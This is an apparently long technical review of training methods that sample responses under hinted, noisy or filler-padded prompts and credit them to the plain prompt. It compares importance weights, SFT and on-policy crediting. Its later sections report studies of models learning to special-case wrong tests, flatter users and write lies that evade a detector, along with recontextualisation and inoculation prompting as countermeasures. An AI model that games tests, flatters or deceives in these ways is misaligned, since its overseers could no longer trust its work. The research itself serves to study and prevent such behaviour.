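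How often the trainer gives hints makes a much larger difference. In the first setting, hinting whenever fewer than a quarter of the plain attempts succeeded gave an average of 50.48, close to the 51.03 from hinting only when all of them failed. Hinting for every response lowered the average to 40.97, far below ordinary GRPO and only 2.5 points above the untrained model. Nath and colleagues explain that too much guidance keeps the model from developing robust reasoning of its own. With enough samples, an exact weight should have prevented this, because it turns hinted samples into unbiased evidence about the plain prompt. The collapse therefore suggests that the weights were too biased or too noisy to train the model without plain samples alongside.

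Another experiment used the model's earlier probability of the token after the plain prompt as the denominator. The ratio then starts at 1, however the hint affected the response, which amounts to crediting the user's prompt without a weight. Training became unstable in that version, while the version with the hint in the denominator was the most stable. This is direct evidence for the weight, although the experiment measured reward during training, not benchmark scores.

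With the hinted denominator, training diverged after about 50 steps unless *clipping* was turned off. Clipping is a standard safeguard that stops a token from contributing to the gradient once its ratio has moved too far from 1 in the direction the update favours. Tokens of hinted responses tend to have low ratios, and Nath and colleagues argue that clipping inflates them. But in the standard formula, a clipped ratio is a constant and gives no gradient. With the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2, a token with a ratio of 0.5 still contributes a gradient that raises its probability if the response succeeded, but contributes none to lower it if the response failed. This imbalance might explain the divergence better than inflated ratios do.

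### Filler text in place of hints

Huang and colleagues apply the same rule to filler text. Their method, LoPE, is also used only after eight plain attempts have failed. It puts 100 to 300 tokens of random pseudo-Latin before the prompt and draws 24 more responses. During training, a response with filler was about as likely to be correct as one from plain resampling, but the successes were spread over noticeably more questions. This helps because one success is enough to make a zero-advantage group usable.

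The trainer then assembles a group of eight responses. Correct responses from the second round replace up to seven failed plain ones, so that at least one failure remains for comparison. The trainer attaches every response to the plain prompt, and the importance ratio for the replacements includes the filler only in the denominator. *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* had already replaced failures with correct responses sampled with hints in this way in 2025.

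Huang and colleagues found that the ratios weaken the update exactly where the filler helped, so LoPE makes two further changes. The first, *policy shaping*, comes from earlier work on learning from a teacher's solutions. It replaces the ratio ρ in the training objective with ρ/(ρ + 0.1). The strength of a token's update depends on the slope of this function and equals 0.1 · ρ/(ρ + 0.1)².

| Ratio ρ | Strength with the plain ratio | Strength after shaping |
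|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.083 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.010 |

Shaping changes which tokens get the larger push, as well as the size of each push. A token that is equally likely with and without the filler (a ratio of 1) gets a third of the push of a token that the filler made ten times likelier (a ratio of 0.1). It gets the same push as a token that the filler made a hundred times likelier (a ratio of 0.01).

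The second change is to the advantages, which Huang and colleagues compute using the mean and standard deviation of all 32 responses instead of the eight in the assembled group. Suppose seven of the 24 new responses are correct. The assembled group then contains seven successes and one failure, so the question looks easy and each success has an advantage of only 0.38, even though the model failed in 25 of 32 attempts. Using all 32 responses raises the advantage to 1.89. When only one response is correct, the same change raises it from 2.65 to 5.57.

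Averaged over mathematics benchmarks, LoPE with both changes outscored GRPO at all three model sizes, by 2.76 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 3.47 at 4 billion and 6.20 at 7 billion. The paper's introduction instead gives 2.79 and 4.62 for the two smaller models. GRPO used fewer samples, so plain resampling with the same budget is a fairer comparison, and LoPE's lead over it on the smallest model was 1.63 points.

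On the 7-billion-parameter model, LoPE without shaping did about as well as plain resampling and GRPO, and the 6.20-point gain appeared only with shaping. Sampling with filler produced more successes, but the model learned little from them with the plain ratios. That gain also reflects the larger advantages, which a trainer could give to plain resampling too, so it does not measure the effect of the filler alone.

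Huang and colleagues then tried other kinds of filler on the smallest model and compared them by *perplexity*, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model. The questions had an average perplexity of 4.8 and the pseudo-Latin filler 25. Genuine Latin sentences with perplexities between 20 and 30, and random sequences of common Latin words (51), worked almost as well as pseudo-Latin. All three gave average scores above 39.6. Random tokens, with a perplexity of about 460,000, harmed training, and in a separate analysis they also distorted the model's internal representation of the question. Common English words did worse than text from a simple statistical model of Latin, although their perplexity was slightly lower (85 against 91). Huang and colleagues think English filler interferes with reasoning in English.

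### Hints for visual problems

*Beacon* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses the weight to train a model that answers questions about pictures and can write Python code to crop, rotate or measure them. When eight attempts without a hint all fail, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro tries to solve the problem. If Gemini succeeds, it condenses its solution into a hint, a numbered list of steps that includes the intermediate result to look for at each step but not the final answer. The model then writes eight responses with the hint in the prompt, and the update credits them to the prompt without it. Like Guide, *Beacon* computes the ratio's denominator with the hint in the prompt to stabilise training.

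About 40% of the groups that had failed completely became usable, but the effect on accuracy was modest. Across 13 benchmarks, adding hints raised average accuracy from 57.10 to 57.62 with ordinary GRPO, and from 57.75 to 58.98 with a version that also rewards the model for using code only where necessary. On five of the benchmarks, which Wang and colleagues ran five times, the gains were 0.69 and 0.28 points. Both comparisons measure the combined effect of hints and extra sampling, without comparing weighted and unweighted updates.

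Wang and colleagues kept clipping at 0.8 and 1.2, and the rewards generally rose over roughly 120 steps, so clipping does not always cause the divergence that Nath and colleagues saw. One difference is that Guide compares hinted responses with the plain failures, whereas Wang and colleagues discard the plain failures and compute advantages among the hinted responses only.

Mixing the two kinds of response can be harmful. For every problem, Zhang and colleagues pooled plain responses with responses that began with part of a teacher's solution. The assisted responses succeeded more often, so they received most of the positive advantages. Their rewards kept rising while those of the plain responses collapsed, until the model could no longer reason without help. Guide is less exposed to this because it pools only after all the plain attempts have failed, so there are no successful plain responses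 whose advantages the assisted ones could lower.

### Small weights on new ideas

The main objection to the rule is that it shrinks the updates from the very responses the trainer changed the prompt to get. If the model would almost never write a solution after the plain prompt, the numerator of the weight is tiny, and so is the update. Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens, of which ten decisive ones are each ten times more likely with the hint and the rest are equally likely either way. The weight of the whole response is then 0.1 to the tenth power, or one ten-billionth.

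*When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) makes a related criticism of ordinary GRPO, where the prompt stays the same and the ratios reflect only small changes in the model since it drew the samples. All the tokens in a response share one advantage, so the ratios mainly determine how the learning signal is divided among tokens and responses. Setting every ratio to 1 left final accuracy about the same, but the ratios in that experiment averaged 1.0004, so removing them could have little effect. Changing the prompt produces much more extreme ratios, so they redistribute more of the signal and ignoring them causes a larger error.

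The small update that exact weights produce is correct, because the success rate under the plain prompt responds very slowly to a solution that the model almost never writes. But it makes training slow. An example is a problem with only two outcomes, right and wrong, each with its own logit, trained with a reward of 1 for the right one, no baseline and a learning rate of 1. With the exact weight, the average update needs about 450 steps to raise the success rate from 0.1% to 1%. If 40% of the hinted responses succeed and the trainer leaves out the weight, three steps are enough.

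All three methods avoid most of this shrinkage by using a separate ratio for each token. In the 1,000-token response, the ten decisive tokens get a tenth of their normal update instead of a ten-billionth, and the other 990 get their full update. This makes hinted successes usable, but the estimate is no longer unbiased, which was the reason for using the weight, because the token ratios don't correct for how rarely the model would reach the decisive point without the hint.

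Two replies to the objection go further in the same direction. Nath and colleagues multiply each token's contribution by 1/(P₉₀ + ρ), where P₉₀ is the 90th percentile of the token ratios in the response. If P₉₀ is 1, tokens with ratios of 0.1 and 10 end up with strengths of 0.09 and 0.91, so a hundredfold difference shrinks to a tenfold one. They report modest but consistent gains in preliminary experiments, which they do not present as conclusive. Huang and colleagues argue that critical reasoning steps often have low probabilities under the plain prompt, so plain ratios undervalue them. Their shaping function gives the decisive tokens in the example three times the push of the others.

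LoPE also departs from the exact average by keeping only the successes from the changed prompt. The benefit is that every failure in the group comes from the plain prompt, so the update penalises mistakes that users would see rather than those typical of the filler. But if one response in 24 is correct, it makes up an eighth of the group that the model learns from, and the recomputed advantage then doubles its influence. The size of the update thus depends on these design choices and no longer estimates the true gradient.

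Cao and colleagues showed that a KL penalty computed under the plain prompt can replace the importance weights in keeping hinted samples from distorting the model. All three methods turn the KL penalty off. Huang and colleagues do so because it would keep the model close to its earlier behaviour, limiting the exploration that the filler is meant to encourage. They also suspect that plain resampling did worse than GRPO on the 4-billion-parameter model because the penalty was off.

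In the invoice example, the true gradient favoured A1, which used only the invoice, over A2, which referred to an instruction the user never gave. Without the weight and the baseline, A2 got 6.5 times the push of A1. With LoPE's shaping function, the figure is about 19 times if each answer counts as a single token. This bias arises because shaping favours responses that are rare without the added words, whether they contain a new idea or just refer to those words.

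This may matter little for LoPE, since its pseudo-Latin filler gives the model no instruction to refer to. A hint, however, contains usable information. Nath and colleagues ask the model not to mention the hint, which can stop it from writing "using the hint", but the model can still rely on a fact that it took from the hint and never derived.

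## Credit the user's prompt without a weight, and what comes along with the response

The simplest way to stop an importance weight from shrinking the update is to leave it out. The trainer samples responses under the exploration prompt, keeps those that fulfil the user's request, and trains the model to give them in response to the user's prompt. This training is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which raises the log probability of a fixed response to a fixed prompt. The argument for this is that a correct proof is correct whatever prompt produced it, so the model should also give it in response to the user's prompt.

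### What the model learns to imitate

Let s be the success rate under x′. The kept responses then follow the distribution

q(y) = π(y|x′, success) = π(y|x′)/s if y succeeds, and 0 if it fails.

SFT maximises the average of log π(y|x) over q. That average is highest when π(y|x) equals q(y) for every response, so the model learns to imitate its own successes under x′. The reward only determines which responses it imitates. A model that always succeeds in the same way under x already has a perfect reward, but SFT would keep changing it until it succeeded in the same mixture of ways as under x′.

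The success rate can fall along the way. Suppose the model solves a geometry problem with coordinates 90% of the time and with an argument about areas 2% of the time, and fails the other 8%. A hint mentions areas, so 80% of the hinted successes use areas and 20% use coordinates. If each kind of response has its own logit, as in the invoice example, one average update at a learning rate of 1 raises the failure rate to 13%, and a second raises it to 16%. This happens because the coordinate solution loses probability faster than the area argument gains it, and the difference goes to wrong answers. The failure rate takes about six updates to get back to 8%, then gradually falls toward zero because q contains no failures.

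There is a guarantee, though a weak one. By Jensen's inequality,

success rate under x ≥ exp(−KL(q ‖ π(·|x))),

where the KL divergence is the average of log(q(y)/π(y|x)) over q. SFT reduces this divergence and so raises the lower bound. In the geometry example, the bound starts at 7% while the true rate is 92%, so the bound can rise while the success rate falls. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, it has almost no success to lose, and the bias is much easier to accept.

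### From distilled instructions to given answers

Sometimes a trainer wants this target. In *context distillation*, the trainer adds instructions while the model generates its responses and removes them for training, so that the model behaves as instructed without seeing the instructions (Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues, 2025, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*). *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) is an early example. Developers have used the method to improve reasoning and to give models a helpful, honest and harmless character. Here x′ defines the behaviour the trainer wants, and an importance weight would only remove that behaviour.

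Zelikman, Wu and colleagues applied the same step to reasoning in *STaR* (2022). Their model answers questions with written reasoning, and the trainer keeps the attempts that reach the right answer. For questions the model gets wrong, the trainer adds the correct answer to the prompt, asks for reasoning that leads to it, and trains on the result as if the prompt had never contained the answer. Checking the final answer is a weak filter for these samples, because the model can pass by working backwards from the answer it was given.

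### A filter that compares guided and unguided attempts

*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, from October 2026, restricts the copied responses to problems where they are most needed. The model first attempts each problem without help and is trained on those attempts with ordinary reinforcement learning. It then tries again with the start of a reference solution and feedback on its earlier attempt. The trainer keeps a guided response only if its reward exceeds that of every unguided attempt at the same problem. With rewards of 0 and 1, the guided response must be correct and all the unguided ones must have failed. An SFT term then trains the model to give the kept responses as answers to the plain prompt.

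The hint for a problem gets one piece of the solution longer after a pass through the data in which every attempt failed, and one piece shorter after a pass in which any attempt succeeded. With four unguided attempts per problem, hints get shorter on average once the model solves the problem without a hint about 16% of the time.

Leaving out the weight makes learning much faster in theory. The paper analyzes a simplified problem with one right and one wrong response. It proves that if strong hints succeed at a constant rate, the expected time to reach a given success rate grows no faster than log(1/p₀), where p₀ is the starting success rate. With plain GRPO, the time grows at least as fast as 1/p₀. Lowering p₀ from 1% to 0.01% doubles log(1/p₀) and multiplies 1/p₀ by 100.

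A simulation tests the filter with faulty hints. Each hard problem requires four difficult decisions, and the reference solutions are consistently wrong about three of the eight types of difficult decision. After three passes through the data, the methods reached these accuracies on new hard problems without hints:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 0.0% |
| SFT on the reference solutions | 12.8% |
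| Guided responses with the filter | 99.5% |

Without the filter, guided training did about as badly as SFT on the references, because the model copied the references' errors. With the filter, the trainer accepted an average of only 7.4 guided responses per run, which was enough because the same difficult decisions recur across problems.

A language model with 3 billion parameters averaged 26.8% accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks with the new method, compared with 19.7% with GRPO and 21.8% with the best earlier hinting method in the comparison. On three benchmarks outside mathematics, the new method scored 32.2% and GRPO 28.3%. These comparisons change the hints, the filter and the SFT term at once, so they do not isolate the effect of crediting the plain prompt.

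### When copying guided answers made a model worse

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Explore with Memory, Learn without It*, tested the copying step more directly. Their exploration prompt is a short dialogue containing the problem, the end of the model's previous answer, the result of checking it, and an instruction to look again and correct the answer. They cleared this memory every fifth step so that the model would not keep refining one bad idea. Adding feedback to a prompt that already contained the previous answer cut the share of new answers that repeated the same error from 62.8% to 35.9%. With 24 checked answers per problem, one model solved 80.84% of problems at least once with memory and 77.44% with independent sampling. Another model solved 84.50% with memory and 78.15% with independent sampling.

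In LEAF, a method by Chen and colleagues, the model first answers the plain prompt. A copy of the model, called the teacher, then reads that answer with a memory in its prompt that had previously led to a success. At every position, the update moves the model's next-token probabilities under the plain prompt towards the teacher's. The model trains on answers it wrote from the plain prompt, not on guided answers, so the trainer does not have to correct for a change of prompt.

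For comparison, Chen and colleagues also applied SFT to the successful guided answers, after the base model had rewritten each one as a self-contained solution without references to earlier attempts. They kept only the correct rewrites. The table gives average accuracy in percent over four answers per question.

| Training | Qwen3-8B, all tests | Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | Olmo-3-7B, all tests | Olmo-3-7B, MATH-500 |
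|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.42 | 84.08 | 59.87 | 89.12 |
| SFT on rewritten guided answers | 58.16 | 76.85 | 58.21 | 81.33 |
| GRPO | 63.10 | 86.53 | 60.43 | 89.33 |
| LEAF | 64.69 | 91.85 | 63.01 | 90.62 |

SFT improved both models' programming and science scores but lowered their scores by more than 7 points on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark where they already did well. Chen and colleagues suggest that imitating answers from a prompt the model never sees pulls it away from its own way of writing. The geometry example shows how this could lower accuracy and may also explain why *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* avoids the loss. That method copies an answer only when every unguided attempt has failed, whereas the SFT baseline also copied answers to problems the models could solve alone.

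As a side effect, training with LEAF made answers 1.6 times as long. Among the methods compared, longer answers went with larger gains, so the extra length may be useful. It may also be a habit that the plain model learned from a teacher prompted to check everything again.

### Distorted pictures and the clean-picture update

*NoisyRollout* also leaves out the weight, but it keeps the failures. Each group contains six responses to the clean picture and six to a distorted one. Even for responses to the distorted picture, the importance ratio uses probabilities given the clean picture in both numerator and denominator, so it starts at 1 and doesn't correct for the difference between the pictures.

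Suppose three of the six clean responses and one of the six noisy ones are right. The group mean is 1/3, so each success has an advantage of 1.41 and each failure −0.71. The update raises the probability of one noisy response and lowers that of the other five. Penalising the failures typical of x′ was a side effect of the baseline in the invoice example, but it is part of the purpose of *NoisyRollout*. When the model misreads the distorted picture and answers wrongly, the update makes that misreading less probable for the clean picture as well.

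A 7-billion-parameter model trained with *NoisyRollout* on 2,100 problems averaged 59.2% on five benchmarks, compared with 57.2% for GRPO with the same number of samples. Across four random seeds, the gain was between 1.2 and 2.0 points. Raising GRPO's temperature or giving it 20 samples per question instead of 12 hardly helped. *NoisyRollout* still did better than GRPO when all 12 samples came from distorted pictures, though not as well as with an even split of distorted and undistorted ones.

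Too large a mismatch lowers accuracy and can make training diverge. When the distortion stayed constant during training, accuracy on problems like those in the training data fell sharply after about 45 steps and ended at 43.9%, below both GRPO (51.4%) and the usual version, which gradually shrinks the distortion (54.9%). Starting with 10% more noise than the best setting left the model at 39.6%, about where it was before training, and starting with 20% more made training diverge. Cropping and rotation also made training diverge, because they often removed information that the question depended on.

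The paper also describes a version that credited each response to the picture it was generated from. This version did not meaningfully improve on GRPO, although the researchers only had enough computing power to try a few settings.

### What a filter on the outcome leaves in

Filtering on the final answer removes wrong answers, but it doesn't check the response's other features, such as its tone, its length, its assumptions and the ideas it considers before settling on one. Among the kept responses, a trait T appears with frequency P(T | x′, success). If T has no effect on success, filtering leaves it as common as it was under x′. An exact importance weight would bring it back to P(T | x, success), its usual frequency among successful answers to the plain prompt. Without the weight, the model learns the trait along with the solution, just as the model in the invoice example learned to cite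 an instruction the user never gave.

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, showed that such a trait can outweigh the outcome that the filter selects for. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. A program can pass the wrong test only by treating that input as a special case, which they counted as a hack. The experiment had four steps:

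1. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests, even by special-casing incorrect ones, and warned that it would otherwise get no reward. Under this prompt, 28% of responses were hacks.
2. The researchers sampled ten responses per problem and selected honest ones. A language model judged which responses were hacks.
3. They removed any remaining hacks and inspected the data by hand, which turned up two or three that the judge had missed. This left 146 responses.
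4. They trained the model on these responses without the system prompt that had encouraged hacking.

Training made the model hack significantly more often on new problems of the same kind, even though every program in its training data was honest. Hacking decreased when the researchers trained on honest responses and kept the original system prompt, so the increase came from crediting the responses to a more innocent prompt.

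The effect probably comes from the reasoning that precedes the code. In half of the reasoning texts the model mentioned the test cases, in 32% it stated an intention to pass the tests, and in 20% it noted that a test was wrong. In one, it considered adding a condition to get around the incorrect expectations but then wrote the correct function. Training on such texts without the system prompt teaches the model to think about satisfying the tests when nobody has asked it to, and it then acts on that thought in other problems.

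Another possible explanation is *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from data that has no visible connection to it, usually data generated by a model of the same origin. To test this, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner trained other OpenAI models on the same responses. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often before this training. But in every model, training without the system prompt led to more hacking than training with it, so subliminal learning cannot be the whole explanation.

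Nobody trained on the programs without the reasoning, which would show whether the reasoning carries the trait. The researchers agreed with readers who asked for this test. They saw the effect in only one programming task and a multiple-choice version of it, where telling a hack from an honest answer required no judge. They stressed that this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. Training on honest responses without the system prompt produced nearly as much hacking as training on actual hacks with it. This is less surprising given that, as one reader pointed out, training on hacks with the prompt attached mostly teaches the model to hack when told to.

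### Turning the effect around

If responses carry over traits from the prompt that produced them, a trainer can choose a prompt that gives them good traits. *Recontextualisation* uses this idea. The trainer samples responses under an instruction that discourages misbehaviour, scores them as usual, and trains the model on them as answers to an instruction that permits or requests misbehaviour. One of the two prompts can instead be neutral, as long as the training prompt is more permissive than the sampling prompt. The aim is to keep a flawed reward from teaching bad habits when the reward is hard to fix.

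The table compares this with the other ways of pairing prompts and responses. The last column describes behaviour under a neutral prompt after training.

| Method | Where the responses come from | Training prompt | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect-labels experiment | A prompt that encourages hacking | Neutral | More than before training, in GPT-4o-mini |
| Context distillation of good conduct | A prompt that discourages misbehaviour | Neutral | Less than with ordinary training |
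| Recontextualisation | A neutral or discouraging prompt | Permits misbehaviour | Less than with ordinary training |
| Inoculation prompting | A fixed dataset that contains misbehaviour | Requests misbehaviour | Less than with ordinary training |

The recontextualisation team tested the method on four tasks, each with a reward that favoured some misbehaviour.

In the first, users asked for a piece of work and named a crude measure of quality, such as whether it contained certain keywords. The trainer sampled 50 responses per request from GPT-4.1-mini, kept the best by that measure, and applied SFT. When the generation and training prompts were the same, the model learned to exploit the measure, even if both prompts told it not to. When the training prompt was more permissive than the generation prompt, the model exploited the measure less. Inviting the model to overfit to the evaluation criteria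 in general reduced exploitation more than describing the particular trick, so a developer may not need to predict exactly what a model will exploit.

The second task used programming problems with one wrong test, and the reward was based on how many tests passed. The best results came from asking for general solutions during generation and permitting hacks during training. In the third, a base model learned to be an assistant from a reward for both quality and *sycophancy* (flattery and excessive agreement). Recontextualisation matched ordinary training on quality and produced less sycophancy.

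The fourth task gives the least convincing evidence. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote emails, and a lie detector that caught 70% of lies helped to set the reward, which favoured undetected lies over honesty. Recontextualisation reduced deception and achieved a higher reward on honest emails than ordinary training. It also did better than a stronger KL penalty. But the researchers later found that many importance ratios had fallen outside GRPO's clipping limits, so those responses had dropped out of the update. Randomly chosen training prompts gave comparable results, and so did ordinary training with artificially skewed ratios. The benefit in this task may therefore have come from smaller updates rather than the meaning of the prompts.

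The researchers also tried a detector that caught 95% of lies, to see what happens when the reward is already good. In the table, deceptive emails get a true reward of zero, and standard errors are in brackets.

| | Deceptive emails | Training reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.2% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Ordinary training | 4.4% (0.7) | 1.97 (0.06) | 1.90 (0.08) |
| Recontextualisation | 6.0% (0.8) | 1.81 (0.03) | 1.71 (0.06) |

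Recontextualisation lowered both rewards, and the difference in deception could be due to chance. When a reader raised this, the recontextualisation team replied that they had claimed the method allows larger gains in reward than a KL penalty strong enough to prevent the misbehaviour. They had never claimed that it could not hurt learning.

Recontextualisation also makes the model somewhat worse at following instructions. In the sycophancy task, the model scored 57.6% on a test of following precise instructions after ordinary training and about 55.5% after recontextualisation. A model repeatedly trained to answer requests for lies with honest emails may become less likely to do as it is told. It is also harder to deliberately make such a model misbehave, which is a problem for developers who want to test a training task for loopholes.

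### Which traits transfer

*Inoculation prompting* isolates the role of the training prompt because it leaves the responses unchanged. The trainer takes a fixed dataset with an unwanted trait, adds a request for that trait to each prompt, and runs SFT. After deployment, users' prompts don't contain the request.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which every response in the training data was in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When each training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model afterwards answered in English but still often used capitals. When the prompts asked for capitals instead, it afterwards answered in Spanish with normal capitalization. In another test, half the dataset was in Spanish and half in French, and adding the Spanish instruction only to the Spanish half produced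 a model that reliably answered in French.

The gradient of SFT offers a simple explanation. Imagine a parameter that raises the logits of all responses with trait T equally. The average push on it is

(share of training responses with T) − (share with T under the credited prompt).

If the credited prompt already makes the model write Spanish nearly every time, the two shares are almost equal and the model's use of Spanish changes little. The capitals are surprising under that prompt, so the model learns them. Tan and colleagues explain their results similarly: when the prompt makes a trait less surprising, there is less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

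This difference also fits the perfect-labels experiment. None of the training responses were hacks, so training directly pushed hacking down, but only weakly for a model that rarely hacked under the plain prompt. Reasoning about the tests was probably much more common in the training data than under that prompt, so training pushed it up. GPT-4.1 hacked often at the start, so the downward push was stronger, and its hacking fell. In recontextualisation, the responses contain less misbehaviour than the permissive prompt would normally produce, so training pushes misbehaviour down.

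If this is right, a prompt that strongly brings out a trait before training should also be good at keeping the model from learning it. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a second paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, measured this on several tasks:

| Unwanted trait | Correlation between bringing out the trait and preventing it |
|---|---|
| Judging restaurant reviews by whether they mention ambiance | 0.90 |
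| Toxic replies on Reddit | 0.69 |
| Hard-coding answers to tests, with the model Mixtral | 0.57 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer in mathematics | 0.57 |

Requests unrelated to the trait, such as a ban on C# code, did much worse than relevant ones. Tan and colleagues similarly found no effect from a prompt that was worded almost like an effective one but didn't mention the trait.

However, the correlation is far from perfect. On the mathematics task, three prompts strongly encouraged agreement but did little to prevent the model from learning it. Replacing "Behave" with "Respond" in "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made that prompt much less effective. Wichers and colleagues also trained a base model, Qwen2-7B, entirely on hard-coded solutions. None of their four prompts made it hard-code anything before training, yet training with two of them left it solving more problems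 correctly than before. A base model has not yet learned to follow instructions, so perhaps it learned to follow these during training, and from then on the prompt accounted for the hard-coding.

A trait that does not transfer to the plain prompt can still be present in the model. Tan and colleagues studied *emergent misalignment*, in which a model that learns one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, becomes hostile in unrelated conversations. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts almost eliminated the hostility under ordinary prompts, though the model still learned to write insecure code. But just telling the model in a later prompt that it writes insecure code could bring the hostility back, and the researchers could not explain why.

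Inoculation also depends on finding a suitable prompt. In tests of emergent misalignment, *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that the usual prompts often failed to elicit the bad behaviour, possibly because the untrained model refused harmful requests. The researchers wrote ten variants, and the best told the model to play a villainous and wicked advisor. For other hard-to-elicit traits, every prompt they used was weak, as they had expected.

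For hints, the same difference predicts that crediting the plain prompt strengthens whatever the hint made more common among correct solutions, including the use of facts the model never derived. Crediting the hinted prompt would strengthen these behaviors only as far as they helped the model succeed, because they are already common under that prompt.

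## Credit the prompt that was used

A trainer can also keep the hint for the update. The model responds to x′, the checker grades the response on the user's request, and the update changes the probability of that response given x′. Liao and colleagues defend this rule, arguing that it keeps training on-policy. They argue that if a trainer samples with the hint but drops it from the log probability, the update is no longer the gradient of any on-policy objective. If the hint is kept, the update is the exact gradient of the success rate under x′.

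Crediting the prompt that was used removes several difficulties in the invoice example. Every importance weight is 1, regardless of response length, and the baseline is harmless again because the samples come from the credited prompt.

But the two prompts have separate logits in that example, so crediting x′ doesn't change the answers users get. The simplest way to share parameters is to give each answer one logit that both prompts use, plus a separate one for each prompt. A step at a learning rate of 1 then raises the euro answer from 30% to 45% under x′ and from 5% to 6.5% under x. Crediting x without a weight and with a baseline of 0.30 also gives 6.5% under x, since the shared logits receive the same push. The side effects are the same too: A2, the answer that cites an instruction the user never gave, gets five times the push of A1. Sharing parameters is therefore not enough, because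 the network also has to share more of the arithmetic than of the habits that make sense only when the added words are there.

### Training on inputs that users never send

In statistics, *covariate shift* means that the training inputs are distributed differently from the deployment inputs, but the correct answer to each input stays the same. Hinted training fits this definition if the hint doesn't change the task. For example, a geometry problem has the same answer with or without "consider the areas". The invoice prompt fits badly because it specifies dollars, while the trainer rewards answers in euros. Crediting x′ in that case also teaches the model to ignore the added words.

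The standard correction for covariate shift weights each training example by how common its input is in deployment relative to training. This weight applies to prompts, whereas the weight in the earlier sections applies to responses. Suppose half of the training prompts carry a hint and users never send such prompts. The hinted half then gets a weight of 0 and the plain half a weight of 2, which leaves only ordinary training on plain prompts. A trainer who credits the hinted prompt therefore can't use this correction and has to rely on the model generalising from hinted prompts to plain ones.

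Some older evidence suggests that large networks can do without such weights. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks with weight ratios of up to 256 to 1. The weights mattered early on, but after enough training the result was mostly indistinguishable from unweighted training. L2 regularisation (a penalty on large parameters) restored some of the effect, but dropout (switching off random units during training) did not. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a theoretical explanation: the effect fades when the model can separate the training data, because of the kind of solution gradient descent tends to reach. Roughly, a network that can get every example right doesn't have to sacrifice one for another. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*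 (2024) adds that weights still matter over a limited number of steps, because they affect the margin between classes and the balance between the two distributions.

These results give the on-policy rule only weak support. They come from training networks on examples with known labels until they fit every example. A reinforcement learning run of a few hundred steps on problems that the model mostly fails is closer to the early phase of that training, when the weights did matter. Results about reweighting also don't apply to a plain prompt that never appears in training.

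### Hints from a compressed solution

SAGE, the method of Liao and colleagues, takes its hints from reference solutions. The model being trained compresses each solution into a plan that describes only the procedure. Hints come in three strengths, and stronger ones retain more of the solution. Because the current model writes the hints, they change as it improves.

For each problem, the model first generates a group of responses without a hint. If they all fail, it writes a hint of strength 1 and tries again, then moves on to strengths 2 and 3 if needed, stopping at the first group that contains a correct response. The update uses only that last group and credits it to the prompt that produced it. SAGE-Light, a version that uses less compute, skips the repeated attempts and raises a problem's hint strength by one whenever fewer than 35% of the responses in the previous pass were correct.

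All responses in a group share one hint. Otherwise, the baseline would compare responses to an easy prompt with responses to a hard one. Liao and colleagues raise this objection to methods that mix plain and hinted responses in one group, but they justify sharing a hint with a weaker argument. They point out that, in the formula for a usable group, variation between hints makes usable groups rarer at a given average success rate. But that loss arises because the group shares its hint. If two equally likely hints have success rates of 10% and 90%, a shared hint gives a usable group of eight 57% of the time, while drawing a hint separately for each response gives one 99% of the time.

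In tests without hints on six mathematics benchmarks, models trained with SAGE beat those trained with GRPO. The gain was 2.0 points for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, 1.2 for Qwen2.5 (7 billion) and 1.3 for Qwen3 (4 billion). An earlier method that used hints from GPT-5.2 scored slightly below GRPO on all three models, so a stronger model does not necessarily write better hints. On Qwen2.5, training took 2.3 times as long with SAGE as with GRPO, and 1.2 times as long with SAGE-Light. Each score comes from the best of ten checkpoints, chosen by average accuracy on the same benchmarks, so all the scores are somewhat inflated and differences of a point deserve caution.

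The hints may have raised accuracy by letting the model learn from problems that would otherwise have given it no training signal. This fits the Llama model, for which the share of problems with no correct response throughout training fell from 40.2% to 30.0%. It fits Qwen3 less well, because accuracy still rose by 1.3 points though the share fell only from 1.3% to 1.0%. Perhaps the hints helped Qwen3 by making rare successes more frequent.

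One ablation changed the credited prompt and nothing else. It used Qwen3 and the 4,500 problems that the model had never solved in earlier training:

| Version | Average accuracy on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| SAGE | 59.2 |
| Hints always at strength 2 | 58.3 |
| Same sampling as SAGE, but the update credits the plain prompt | 56.5 |

This is good evidence against dropping the hint without any correction. It leaves the weighted update untested, and it comes from one model and one set of problems.

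The number of problems that needed a hint also fell during training. Liao and colleagues interpret this as progress on the plain prompts, and it must be, because a problem gets a hint only after the model's attempts on the plain prompt fail. It is less clear how much of that progress came from the hinted samples, because the model was also learning from problems it could solve without hints.

### Hint reliance

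Xia and colleagues also credit the hinted prompt, but they doubt that every hinted success is worth learning from. For a response y sampled with a hint, they define its *hint reliance* as

ρ(y) = log π(y|x′) − log π(y|x).

ρ(y) is minus the logarithm of the importance weight. A value of 0 means the response is equally likely with and without the hint, and a value of 3 means the hint makes it about twenty times as likely. The reliance ρ of the hint is the average of ρ(y) over the correct hinted responses.

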